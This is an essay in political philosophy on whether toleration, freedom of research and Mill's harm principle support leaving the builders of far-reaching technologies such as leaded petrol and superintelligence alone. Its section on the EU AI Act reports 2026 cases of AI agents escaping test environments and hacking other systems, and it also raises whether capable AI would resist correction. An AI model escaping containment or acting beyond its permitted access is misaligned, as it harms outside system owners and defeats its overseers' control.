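# Toleration arguments and technologies that reshape everyone's lives

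## Toleration and the argument for leaving builders alone

Toleration means choosing not to interfere with something one objects to, because there are stronger reasons to leave it alone. The idea took its modern form during Europe's wars of religion, when Catholics and Protestants who thought each other damned had to decide whether to keep fighting. Philosophers later extended it from worship to opinions, and then to unusual ways of living. More recently, inventors, policy analysts and some legislators have applied much the same reasoning to technology. They argue that people in a free society should not stop a researcher or a company from building something just because they dislike it.

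Few people would dispute that reasoning when the project is a hobby or a minor invention. It is harder to assess when the project affects everyone, no one can opt out, and it is hard to reverse. Leaded petrol came close to fitting this description. Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably fit it better if anyone built it.

### What toleration consists of

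The philosopher Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, divides toleration into three components. The first is objection. A person who tolerates a practice must think it wrong or bad, since otherwise they are indifferent to it or approve of it. The second is acceptance, a set of positive reasons for leaving the practice alone. Forst adds in *Between Domination and Justice* that these reasons outweigh the objection without cancelling it. The third is rejection, the point at which the reasons against a practice outweigh the reasons for tolerating it, and toleration ends.

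All three are visible in the Edict of Nantes, which Henry IV of France issued in 1598 after more than three decades of civil war. The Catholic crown still believed that its Protestant subjects were in error. It let them worship because the likely alternative was more war, but it restricted their public services to specified places outside Paris. Forst treats the Edict as a case of toleration by permission, in which a ruler lets a minority live differently so long as it accepts its lower standing. A ruler can also withdraw that permission, as Louis XIV did when he revoked the Edict in 1685.

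Later writers wanted acceptance to rest on more than a king's convenience. John Locke argued in 1689 that the care of souls is between each person and God and is not the state's business. A few years earlier, Pierre Bayle had appealed to reciprocity, arguing that people of every faith can grasp certain principles of respect, which nobody's religious certainty overrides. Bayle had good reason to look for a new argument, because Augustine had accepted the familiar idea that true faith must come from within and still ended up defending force. Augustine argued that coercion combined with good teaching could help people see the truth.

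Forst concludes that toleration is a dependent concept, which supplies no reasons of its own for objecting, accepting or rejecting. To argue that a technology's builder should be left alone, someone who appeals to toleration therefore still has to explain why the objection should give way.

Forst also holds that toleration has to be voluntary. Someone who hates a practice but can't stop it is only enduring it, although even a powerless group counts as tolerant if it would not suppress the practice given the power to do so. So a plea for toleration makes most sense when addressed to those who could interfere, such as a government or a majority. A villager downwind of a smelter usually lacks that power and so is not in a position to tolerate it.

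### Four ideas the argument draws on

Defenders of builders seldom rely on toleration alone. Four other ideas from liberal political philosophy do much of the work.

The harm principle is John Stuart Mill's rule, from *On Liberty* (1859), that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Neither their own good nor the majority's distaste is a sufficient reason.

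Liberal neutrality is the view that the state should not favour one person's conception of the good, or view of what makes a life worth living, over another's. On this view, a government may not ban a monastery because it thinks monks waste their lives, or subsidise one because it thinks monastic life is worthwhile.

Public reason is the requirement that political power be justified by reasons that citizens with different outlooks can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places it between two more familiar tests, actual consent and truth. A rule can meet the requirement without everyone having agreed to it, but being based on a correct doctrine isn't enough.

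Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce decisions for others. A decree from someone without that right may be good policy, but it is not legitimate.

### The toleration argument

Put into steps, the argument runs like this.

1. People reasonably disagree about the project.
2. Disapproval alone does not justify interfering with what is someone's own affair.
3. Research and invention are the builder's own affair, or they reach other people only by those people's choice.
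4. So others should leave the project alone.

Hardly anyone writes out the toleration argument for leaving builders alone in full. The closest idea in current policy debate is "permissionless innovation", a phrase that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has done much to popularise. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) compares precautionary regulation to a court that treats the accused as guilty until proven innocent, and wants AI ventures treated as innocent until proven guilty. In an interview with the Manhattan Institute, he allows an exception where someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. *Protecting our right to compute* (2025), an opinion piece in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, similarly rules out restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

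Montana has put a version of this into law. The Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings -- intent* (2025) derives a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including computers, from the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. Any government restriction on the lawful use of computing resources must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Thierer welcomed the bill, explaining in the R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that such a right "essentially reverses the burden of proof on digital innovators".

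These texts defend a presumption of liberty, the rule that people who interfere with conduct must justify doing so, while people who act need not. This is a sensible default, but it differs from the claim in step 3 that building is the builder's own affair. The presumption assigns the burden of justification but leaves open what would meet it, and Thierer concedes as much by making an exception for serious harm. The courtroom comparison is also limited. A criminal trial concerns an act already committed, so waiting for proof does not allow the crime to happen, but conclusive proof that an invention is dangerous may come only once it has done damage.

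The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, and whether that step holds depends partly on the kind of complaint the objectors have. Suppose two neighbours oppose a chemist's new fuel additive, one because it is impious to meddle with nature and the other because the fumes are making the children ill. Forst's theory deals well with the impiety complaint. An objection that depends on one contested view of the good life cannot justify force against people who may reasonably reject that view, however deeply the objector holds it. The complaint about the fumes is different, because the chemist does not need any religion to see why poisoning children matters. Big projects tend to attract both kinds of complaint, and answering the religious objection does not answer the objection about harm.

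One reply to this is that persecutors also said the practices they suppressed affected everyone. Sixteenth-century magistrates believed that heresy endangered the souls of neighbours and the peace of the realm. If that had been enough to rule out toleration, it would never have begun. The two cases differ in the evidence for the alleged harm. Only people who shared a particular faith could establish the danger to souls, whereas physicians of any faith can measure lead in blood. Forecasts about technologies that do not yet exist do not rest on revelation either, and people can debate them with shared methods, but those methods leave a great deal unsettled.

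### Three conclusions that need separate arguments

Even if all four steps are sound, "leave the project alone" can mean that nobody should forcibly stop the builder, that the builder does no wrong, or that the order the project brings about is legitimate, so that others have no standing to complain about living under it. People who accept it in one sense often go on to assert it in another.

Jeremy Waldron's article "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) shows why an act can be wrong even if it would also be wrong to prevent it by force. One of Waldron's examples is a lottery winner who spends the whole prize on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. The winner acts badly, but it would still be wrong for anyone to seize the money or compel the gift. Waldron sees no contradiction, because saying that someone has a right to do something means that others must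 not interfere. It does not follow that the act is good, or even permissible.

A course outline from Pomona College distinguishes two claims in Waldron's article. The weak claim is that there can be a right to do wrong, and the strong claim is that the nature of rights requires there to be one. Waldron defends the strong claim by arguing that rights protect choices in the parts of life that matter most, such as speech, politics and the use of one's property. If rights covered only acts that morality neither requires nor forbids, they would protect little except trivial preferences.

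Philosophers still dispute whether people have a right to do wrong. Ori Herstein, in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, argues from personal autonomy that they do: people cannot make their own moral character without some protected room to choose badly. Herstein grants that some objections reduce how often this reason applies and how much it weighs. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) denies that autonomy needs such a right, since permissible acts already differ enough in moral quality to give people significant choices. It attributes the intuition that we should let others do wrong to caution, because interfering by mistake is usually a graver risk than holding back by mistake. If so, the protection may not cover a project for which holding back is the graver risk.

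The weak claim is enough to keep the two conclusions apart. Even if a government has no good ground for banning a laboratory's work, colleagues may still judge the work reckless and refuse to join it, and a funder may withdraw. The laboratory can't answer them with "You have no right to stop me", because they aren't trying to stop it. *Liberal Tolerance for an Intolerant Age* (2024), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, shows how easily the ideas blur when it credits liberal societies with giving people "the permission and even the right to do wrong". That is true of legal permission, but moral permission to do wrong would be a contradiction.

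The inference also fails in the other direction, because it can be permissible to stop someone who has done nothing wrong. Health officers, for example, may be justified in quarantining a traveller who unknowingly carries a dangerous infection. Others might likewise be permitted to stop an innocent builder.

Legitimacy requires a further argument. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) distinguishes justifying a type of state, which means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than the alternatives, from showing that a particular state is legitimate. On the Lockean view that Simmons defends, a state's legitimacy depends on its actual history with the people it rules, and above all on their consent. Simmons gives the example of a minimal state, one that protects everybody and redistributes nothing, which outsiders impose on a population entirely by force. Philosophers might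 be able to justify that type of state, but this one would still have no special right to rule. Not everyone separates justification and legitimacy so sharply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, while Philip Pettit thinks a state can be illegitimate if it imposes a just order in an inappropriate way.

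Most inventions give their builders no authority over other people. The question of legitimacy arises when a private project starts to set terms on which others have to live. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that large technology companies have reached this point, exercising public authority in practice without the usual public authorisation. Fair internal procedures can improve how such a company uses its power, but they do not justify its having that power. Someone could accept all of this and still oppose forcible intervention, perhaps because the likely intervener would be worse.

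### What makes a project one that affects everyone

Under this definition, a project has wide reach, individuals cannot refuse it, and it is hard to reverse. Each condition is a matter of degree, and a project can score high on one and low on another. Four cases show the range.

A project's reach is how many people it affects, and how deeply. A private religion mostly affects its members and their children, who did not choose it. The car affects nearly everyone, though it affects a person beside a motorway far more than a person on a remote island. Leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, put a poison into the air that both drivers and non-drivers breathed, and geochemists later found traces of lead pollution in Greenland's snow. The reach of superintelligence is a forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports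 that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction. Extinction would affect everyone, and the benefits that enthusiasts expect, in medicine for example, would also spread very widely.

A person may want to avoid using something or avoid being exposed to it. The relevant test is exit, a real option to live without a practice or technology and not suffer unbearable hardship. An adult can usually leave a religion, though leaving a close-knit sect may mean losing one's family. Many city dwellers manage without owning a car, but in a town with no buses, not owning one can mean losing a job. People without cars are still exposed to traffic in both places. Switching to unleaded petrol did almost nothing to reduce a motorist's own exposure to lead, because they went on breathing the lead from everyone else's fuel. Superintelligence would probably be similar.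 A person can refuse to use any AI system, but that would not protect them if someone else's system went badly wrong.

Reversal can likewise mean either ending a practice or undoing its effects. Believers can abandon a religion, and its buildings can become libraries. Ending dependence on the car is possible, but it would mean rebuilding suburbs over decades. In his best historical example, reported in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and automobiles at the outset, and that only trial and error made them safer. That is a fair point about machines whose failures left engineers able to try again, though the improvements came too late for the people killed by early cars. Governments did get rid of leaded petrol, but slowly. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, and ending sales did not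 remove the lead from the soil or undo the damage to children's brains.

Superintelligence is the disputed case. Mistakes with it might be as recoverable as those with earlier machines if people could still correct the system or switch it off, but otherwise there might be no second attempt. That worry helps explain a statement that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), its signatories wanted a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. They also asked for strong public buy-in, so their demands concerned who decides as well as the danger.

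A technology's reach and people's inability to refuse it count against step 3, since a project is hardly the builder's own affair if it changes the lives of people who never chose it. Difficulty of reversal counts against the conclusion that society should "leave it alone". A society can later stop tolerating a reversible practice, as governments eventually did with the sale of leaded petrol, but if a change can't be reversed, deciding to wait and see may settle the matter for good.

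## What freedom of research protects

Someone building a technology that changes everyone's lives can hardly call the project private, but may still claim a scientist's freedom. Freedom of research is the freedom to choose questions, investigate them and publish the answers without permission from a government or a church. If it also covers building things, it supports leaving the builder alone however many people the project affects. What this freedom covers depends on why research should be free.

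### Why research should be free

Bayertz (2006), in *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom*, observes that people usually take scientific freedom for granted and seldom try to justify it. Bayertz examines three classic arguments and concludes that each relies on a different understanding of science, and so justifies a different type of science. Some of their assumptions also no longer match how researchers work. Anyone who appeals to scientific freedom therefore has to explain which activity they mean and why it deserves protection.

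Curiosity is a very old reason for protecting research. Aristotle opened the *Metaphysics* by remarking that all human beings by nature desire to know, and many scientists still think understanding is worth having even if nothing useful comes of it. That is a good reason to leave an astronomer alone. It is a much weaker reason to let someone release a new organism into the wild, since the release satisfies curiosity only so far as people learn something from it that they could not learn in a sealed greenhouse.

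A different defence treats research as part of freedom of thought. If people may believe what they like but may not look for evidence, their beliefs will depend on what others let them see. This argument strongly supports protecting reading, calculating, observing and arguing, and it extends to many experiments. It does little to justify protecting manufacturing, because a person can think freely about a fuel additive without putting it in anyone's petrol.

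Politicians tend to prefer the argument from usefulness, citing vaccines and semiconductors. Usefulness does justify building things, since a vaccine helps people only once it is made. But anyone who defends a project by its benefits also has to weigh its harms, and is then no longer claiming a freedom that holds whatever the consequences.

Wilholt (2010), in *Scientific freedom*, reconstructs two more careful arguments. The epistemological argument is that science is a collective effort, and that researchers need freedom to organise it efficiently. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi illustrated this in 1962 with a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If one manager assigns the pieces, the group can work only as fast as the manager can think. But if the helpers all work in sight of one another, each can see what the others have just fitted and decide where to be most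 useful. Scientists do something similar when they choose their own problems and read each other's results.

Polanyi's puzzle analogy is a reason not to let a ministry choose every chemist's next experiment, but it doesn't justify a chemist in exposing a town to the result. The argument also depends on openness, because the helpers have to see each other's pieces. It gives less support to a company that keeps its methods secret than to a university laboratory that publishes them, since outsiders can't adjust their own work to what they can't see.

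Wilholt's political argument is that citizens rely on scientific knowledge to decide what to vote for, so if the major political powers control how researchers produce that knowledge, they can shape what citizens want. The history of leaded petrol suggests that powerful companies can pose a similar danger. For decades, much of the American research on its health effects came from an industry-funded laboratory. When the geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that people were carrying far more lead in their bodies than was natural, he lost research funding.

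The political argument is an excellent reason to protect Patterson's measurements, because citizens needed to know what lead was doing to them. It gives no comparable reason to protect the companies that sold the additive, even though their chemists had also discovered it through research, because citizens could learn about lead's effects without anyone putting more of it in the air.

Wilholt concludes that both arguments depend on preconditions and that people must weigh the arguments against competing interests each time they apply them. An appeal to scientific freedom should therefore start a public debate about the ends and means of science, never close one.

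### When inquiry becomes action

Mill defended an almost unlimited freedom of opinion, but he wrote in *On Liberty* that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". His example was the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor. He thought a newspaper should be free to print it, but that someone who shouts it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment, because there the words incite the mob to attack the dealer. Mill also wanted people to be free to try experiments in living, but only at their own risk.

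A scientist who publishes a paper on how a virus spreads is in roughly the newspaper's position. One who carelessly releases the virus is in a worse position than the speaker outside the house, because the mob can still decide to go home, while the virus infects people without anyone else choosing to act.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argues that modern technology has changed the nature of human action. Earlier moral thinkers, he says, could treat making things as ethically neutral. A farmer's plough did no lasting harm to the earth, and the effects of most acts stayed close to the people who did them, so nobody blamed a well-meaning person for distant consequences. According to Jonas, the effects of modern technology spread widely, build on one another and may be irreversible, and our ability to predict them has fallen behind our ability to cause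 them. He concludes that morality must now govern making things, and must do so through public policy.

In a 1976 essay for the *Hastings Center Report*, Jonas applied this to research. Scientists had once claimed the immunity that belongs to pure thought, which seemed fair when they mostly contemplated things, such as the stars, without affecting them. Modern researchers intervene in what they study, using powerful equipment and often working for sponsors who want a practical result. Jonas therefore held that they are already acting in the world and must answer for their actions as other people do.

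Jonas's argument is correct but limited, and research still deserves some special protection. Most experiments directly affect only a Petri dish or a spreadsheet. Jonas gives us a reason to ask how a particular experiment affects people outside the laboratory, and a great many won't affect them at all.

Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, places scientific research on a continuum between thinking and doing. The paper responds to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued that scientists should not pursue inquiries that would foreseeably harm people who are already disadvantaged. Kitcher had in mind research into supposedly innate differences between races or sexes. He thought the duty to protect disadvantaged people outweighs any duty to seek the truth, but he still opposed official bans. If a government forbade the research, he argued, prejudiced people would conclude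 that it was hiding an uncomfortable truth, and the people the ban was meant to protect would be worse off.

Kitcher's position resembles Waldron's in that the research can be wrong even though the state should not stop it. Victor objects that informal pressure from other scientists would arouse the same suspicion as a ban, and that legal limits at least protect people whom self-regulation may overlook. Either way, the worry about backfiring applies mainly to research that does harm by changing what people believe. A ban on studying racial differences might strengthen belief in them, but a ban on releasing a virus doesn't carry a similar risk.

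### A shield for science or a right of citizens

A right to research could mean different things depending on what rights are for. Mark Brown and David Guston (2009) contrast the liberal and republican conceptions of rights from political theory. On the liberal conception, a right protects its holder against social and political interference, so a right to research shelters scientists from the rest of society. On the republican conception, a right is a claim to membership in a political community, and its best protection is a healthy democratic culture. A right to research would then tie science more closely to society.

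Brown and Guston prefer the republican conception. They think every citizen should have a general right to free inquiry, but that this right does not necessarily cover all scientific research. Citizens should consider how a project contributes to democracy when judging whether the right covers it. A scientist who claims the right is opening a discussion about which inquiries deserve public support, much as Wilholt recommends.

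Their view fits public funding well. In 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion in bonds to stem cell research, and nobody could plausibly have claimed that money as a right against interference. The view is less reassuring to researchers who fund their own work and have unpopular findings. Patterson contributed a great deal to democracy by measuring lead, but the officials and companies around him did not see it that way at the time. People want research protected from interference partly because majorities can be wrong about which inquiries are worthwhile.

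The republican conception of freedom of research more naturally fits a project that affects everyone. Treating that freedom as a shield protects the builder from other people's interference, but the builder is also changing the lives of those people, who are citizens too. They could firmly protect inquiry against majorities and still want a say in what gets built.

### Banning research to suppress knowledge

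Governments could easily abuse the distinction between inquiring and building. An official who fears a finding can call the experiment dangerous and stop it, which prevents the finding without any need to censor it. Ram (2017) argues in *Science as Speech* that US courts should guard against this by applying the First Amendment, which protects free speech, whenever a government regulates research to prevent people from learning something.

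Ram begins with the purpose of free speech, which on most theories is to let people govern themselves, look for the truth or develop their own minds. All of these require access to ideas that the state dislikes. The freedom to speak and listen means little if the state can stop anyone from discovering certain facts. Research on gun violence might show that carrying guns openly saves lives or that it leads to more deaths, and a legislature that banned the research would distort the debate by keeping that evidence out. Courts already protect philosophy and art, which produce knowledge through reasoning and expression, and Ram thinks experiments deserve similar attention.

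Ram rejects two broader arguments. Some scholars claim that an experiment is a form of expression, but running a procedure usually communicates nothing. Others argue that the law must protect research because publishing depends on it. Ram replies that the same reasoning would protect baking a cake if the baker planned to write about it.

To decide whether a rule is acceptable, Ram adapts a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a protester who burned his draft card. The government must have the constitutional power to make the rule. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing the production of knowledge, and it must restrict research no more than that interest requires.

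Ram applies the test to bird flu. In 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to withhold details of experiments that had made the H5N1 virus highly transmissible among ferrets, which catch the same flu viruses as humans. The board feared that someone would repeat the work to cause harm. It changed its mind after an international summit, and the journals published in full. Ram thinks a compulsory ban motivated by that fear would probably have been unconstitutional, because it would have aimed to stop people from knowing something. It would also have achieved little, because one of the research teams was in the Netherlands. But a rule confining the work to secure laboratories would probably have been constitutional, because it guards against infection from the experiment itself.

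Human cloning research raises a different hazard, the exploitation of women who provide eggs. The South Korean scientist Woo Suk Hwang used more than 2,000 eggs from 129 women, obtained some of them unethically, and faked his results. Ram thinks legislators may restrict cloning research to protect women from exploitation, since that purpose is unrelated to what the research might reveal.

Ram allows that a ban might survive if certain knowledge could be used only to do harm. The same advisory board once suggested a possible example, an experiment with no apparent public health benefit that would create a pathogen unlikely to arise in nature. But the board seems to have worried about the pathogen at least as much as the knowledge.

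Ram's argument is persuasive about bans meant to keep people ignorant. How well it would work in court is less clear, because legislators can claim an innocent purpose for a rule that has a bad one. In *O'Brien* itself, the justices upheld the protester's conviction and held that an alleged motive to silence dissent was not grounds for striking down the law. A government that wanted to suppress a line of research might pass the test by citing safety.

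Weinstein (2009), in *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*, would leave more to legislators than Ram does. The Supreme Court had never squarely decided whether the Constitution guarantees a right to do research. Weinstein suggests that courts ask whether a restriction really threatens fundamental individual rights or mainly raises questions of general social welfare, which elected representatives should settle. Under either approach, though, a ban meant to keep citizens ignorant about guns or lead would look like a threat to individual rights.

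### When learning and building are the same act

Ram's distinction is hardest to apply when an experiment creates the thing people fear. The ferret experiments partly did this, since they produced a virus as well as a finding. Training a large AI model is a clearer case. The developer gathers a huge amount of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Researchers can use smaller models to estimate how good those predictions will be, but they often find out what the model can do only by testing it once it exists.

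Suppose a legislature bans training models above a certain size. Ram's argument counts heavily against the ban if its purpose is to stop people from learning how such models work. But if the legislature acts because such a model might be stolen or might behave in ways its developers can't control, it is regulating a hazard that the experiment creates, which is much closer to requiring a secure laboratory for a dangerous virus.

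The legislature would still have to restrict research no more than necessary. If developers could contain the model reliably, a rule requiring containment would be better than a ban, because researchers could keep studying the model. If nobody knew how to contain it, a ban might be the mildest rule that worked, but it would stop researchers from studying such a model directly. Ram recognises that a rule that leaves researchers with no credible alternative may raise constitutional concerns, even if its purpose is innocent. In cloning research, scientists had alternatives such as reprogramming adult cells, and Ram thinks this helped to justify restrictions.

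AI researchers have alternatives too, including theory and experiments on smaller models. Defenders of training can reasonably reply that a smaller model may lack the property that most needs studying. For example, experiments on a weak system may not show whether a very capable one would resist correction. But that reply also gives everyone else a reason to worry, because it implies that developers must build the system before they know whether anyone can control it. Freedom of research is a good reason to look hard for a safer way of learning the same thing, but it does not justify exposing everyone else to the danger if no safer way exists.

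A model's weights are also information, so defenders can argue that a company that posts them online is publishing a result rather than handing out a machine. American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government restricted people from posting the source code of encryption programs online. Weinstein recounts how the main cases ended without a clear answer. In one, a panel of judges decided by two to one that the rule was an unconstitutional restraint on publication, but their court withdrew the decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rule, and the challenge lapsed. In another, an appeals court revived a professor's challenge but did not decide how demanding the constitutional test should be.

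Code and model weights can be both speech and tools. The arguments for free inquiry apply fully when people read code or weights to understand something. Running a program to break into a hospital's computers is an action, even if every line of the program would be fit to publish in a journal.

### A right to compute

Montana's *Right to compute* law (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) avoids these distinctions by protecting the tools themselves. It requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

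The wording comes from strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to legislation. Most laws need only a rational connection to a legitimate goal. Under strict scrutiny, the goal must be compelling, meaning among the most important a government can have, such as protecting lives. The law must also be narrowly tailored, restricting people no more than the goal requires. Suppose a Montana county banned all data centres because one of them kept its neighbours awake. Stopping the noise might well count as a compelling interest, because the Act lists preventing nuisances from data centres as an example. The ban would still probably fail, because a limit on noise would solve the problem without closing quiet data centres.

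The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines computational resources very broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. The preamble cites technology leaders' own warnings that some uses of powerful computing pose high risks to public health and safety. The Act's examples of compelling interests are more modest. They cover nuisances, fraud, harmful deepfakes and risk management for critical infrastructure. The list is open-ended, so a court could add the prevention of a catastrophe.

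The section on infrastructure is fairly lenient. A company that lets an AI system control a critical facility must write a risk management policy, but it may do so after deploying the system. The bill's title at one stage referred to "shutdown capabilities", but the enacted version does not require them.

The Montana right is far stronger than the protection Ram proposes for science. The intermediate *O'Brien* test requires an important interest but not a compelling one. Ram would also let the state regulate research methods fairly freely, as long as it wasn't trying to suppress knowledge. The Montana right applies whether or not the owner is trying to learn anything, so it covers cryptocurrency miners as well as physicists. Its legal basis is property and free expression, so arguments about the value of inquiry explain only a small part of it.

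The Act also has limits. It binds only the state and its local governments, so federal law still applies. It protects computing only for lawful purposes, so a later legislature could make a particular purpose unlawful, although courts might well hold that restriction to the same test.

A New Hampshire proposal would have gone further by amending the state constitution to say that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". According to the New Hampshire General Court's docket for *relating to the right to compute* (2025), a House committee voted 17 to 0 against the proposal in November 2025, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

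Supporters had more success with an ordinary bill, HB 1124. The bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026), followed Montana's law but drew on the right to privacy as well as property and expression. NetChoice, a technology trade association, welcomed its strict scrutiny standard in testimony titled *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative policy organisation with a similar model bill, also testified in favour. It praised HB 1124 for shifting the burden of proof, much as Thierer had praised Montana's law.

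The House passed HB 1124 by voice vote in March, the same week it killed several proposed safeguards on AI and data centres, according to Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. The bill then went to the Senate but did not become law. Citizens Count, a group that tracks New Hampshire legislation, lists it as sent to interim study on its page *HB 1124 (2026)*. A legislature can therefore choose to grant strict scrutiny for computing, but the New Hampshire votes suggest that even politicians who dislike regulation may hesitate to do so.

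### International law and the European exemption

International law protects research more directly. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Legal experts commonly take this right to include protection from the harmful effects of science, so the article gives grounds for limiting research as well as protecting it. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it.

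The Covenant also says that governments may limit these rights only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the rights, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant explained in 2020 that limits must also be proportionate, so governments should choose the least restrictive measure that would work. The committee also endorsed precaution when an action may lead to unacceptable harm but scientists are not yet certain about it.

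Germany's Federal Constitutional Court weighed these considerations in 2010, when it upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms without waiting for proof of harm. The German constitution protects scientific freedom in very strong terms, and the judges accepted that the rules interfered with it. But they held that legislators had a special duty of care, because scientists had not yet settled the long-term effects and modified material might be impossible to recall once it had spread.

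The European Union's AI Act draws a different boundary, exempting the research, testing and development of AI models before a company puts them on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The scope of this exemption became an issue in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption put such tests outside the Act. According to Reuters, Bloomberg had reported by early December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month.

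The Act's wording gives some support to both sides. It defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape does not fit that definition very well, because nobody intended to run a trial on someone else's computers. But the agents did act in the real world, and it would be odd if a company faced fewer duties for losing control of a test than for planning one outside the laboratory. Even exempt research must comply with other EU law, including rules on hacking and data protection.

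Whatever a court decides about the wording, the case for freedom of research does not require a broad exemption here. Tests merit exemption because they are supposed to affect only the people running them. If a test breaks into an outsider's system, the owner has the same complaint as if a commercial product had done it. A regulator could investigate the breach and demand better containment without forbidding research into the agents' capabilities.

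### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies were in a dispute over research that was close to pure mathematics. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods based on different mathematics. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

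The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published. They said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies also brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems, which they had expected to take several more years.

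The joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. Cryptographers come to trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If they stopped trying, everyone would be relying on systems whose flaws nobody had looked for. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and an adversary might find the same flaw and keep it secret.

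This is one of the best cases for freedom of research, because finding a flaw does not create it. The weaknesses in these codes already existed, whereas the scientists who made bird flu spread among ferrets created a new danger. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that others could too, although the companies have not disclosed whether they found the same ones. On Ram's view, a compulsory pause would also be suspect, since its purpose would be to prevent discovery. A request is different, and Ram thinks the government's earlier requests to virologists were probably constitutional.

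The NSA's reported request had some merit, though. A flaw does more damage once someone knows how to exploit it, and replacing cryptography takes time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies expect to finish switching their own systems by mid-2027. Most people can't switch, because they depend on whatever their bank or hospital uses. If a method leaked before those institutions had changed their systems, the public would suffer much of the harm from research they had no chance to decline. Whether a pause would help depends on how soon adversaries would have found the flaws anyway, and nobody outside the companies and the government has much evidence about that.

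Secrecy also makes it harder for the companies to rely on the epistemological argument. Polanyi's helpers need to see one another's work, and outside cryptographers can't check or improve methods that the companies keep to themselves. The companies have a good reason for withholding them, which is public safety, but this shows that they too accept limits on the freedom to publish.

Goldwasser's argument supports searching for flaws in codes, but it does not settle whether a company should build an ever more capable model to do the searching, since such a model can do many things besides mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat the two differently. They defend their own testing as good practice in cryptography, while adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

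## What the harm principle permits

Mill's harm principle sets out when society may consider interfering with what someone does. Mill did not say that everything else is permissible, and he did not require proof of harm. The principle therefore doesn't support a developer who can't rely on freedom of research and argues instead that society has no business interfering with a project because nobody has proved it will harm anyone.

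### What Mill left open

Mill gives people complete freedom in the part of life that affects only themselves, or that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". He knew that almost anything a person does eventually affects others, so he counted only direct effects. A man may ruin himself through extravagance. If he then can't pay his debts, society may punish him for failing his creditors, though not for the extravagance.

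Mill says society has jurisdiction over conduct that damages other people's interests. Society may still decide not to interfere, just as a court with jurisdiction over a dispute can find for the defendant. Mill's example in *On Liberty* is a competitive examination, where the successful candidate gains at the expense of the others, who have wasted their effort. Mill thinks the losers have no right to be spared this, because people do better on the whole when everyone can compete without worrying about disappointed rivals. Society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

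Mill writes that trade "is a social act", because anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests, and society could in principle control it. He supports free trade because it makes goods cheap and good, provided that buyers can go elsewhere, and he says that this argument is separate from the principle of individual liberty. A company that sells a new fuel to the world can therefore appeal to the good results of leaving producers alone, but its critics can answer with evidence of bad results.

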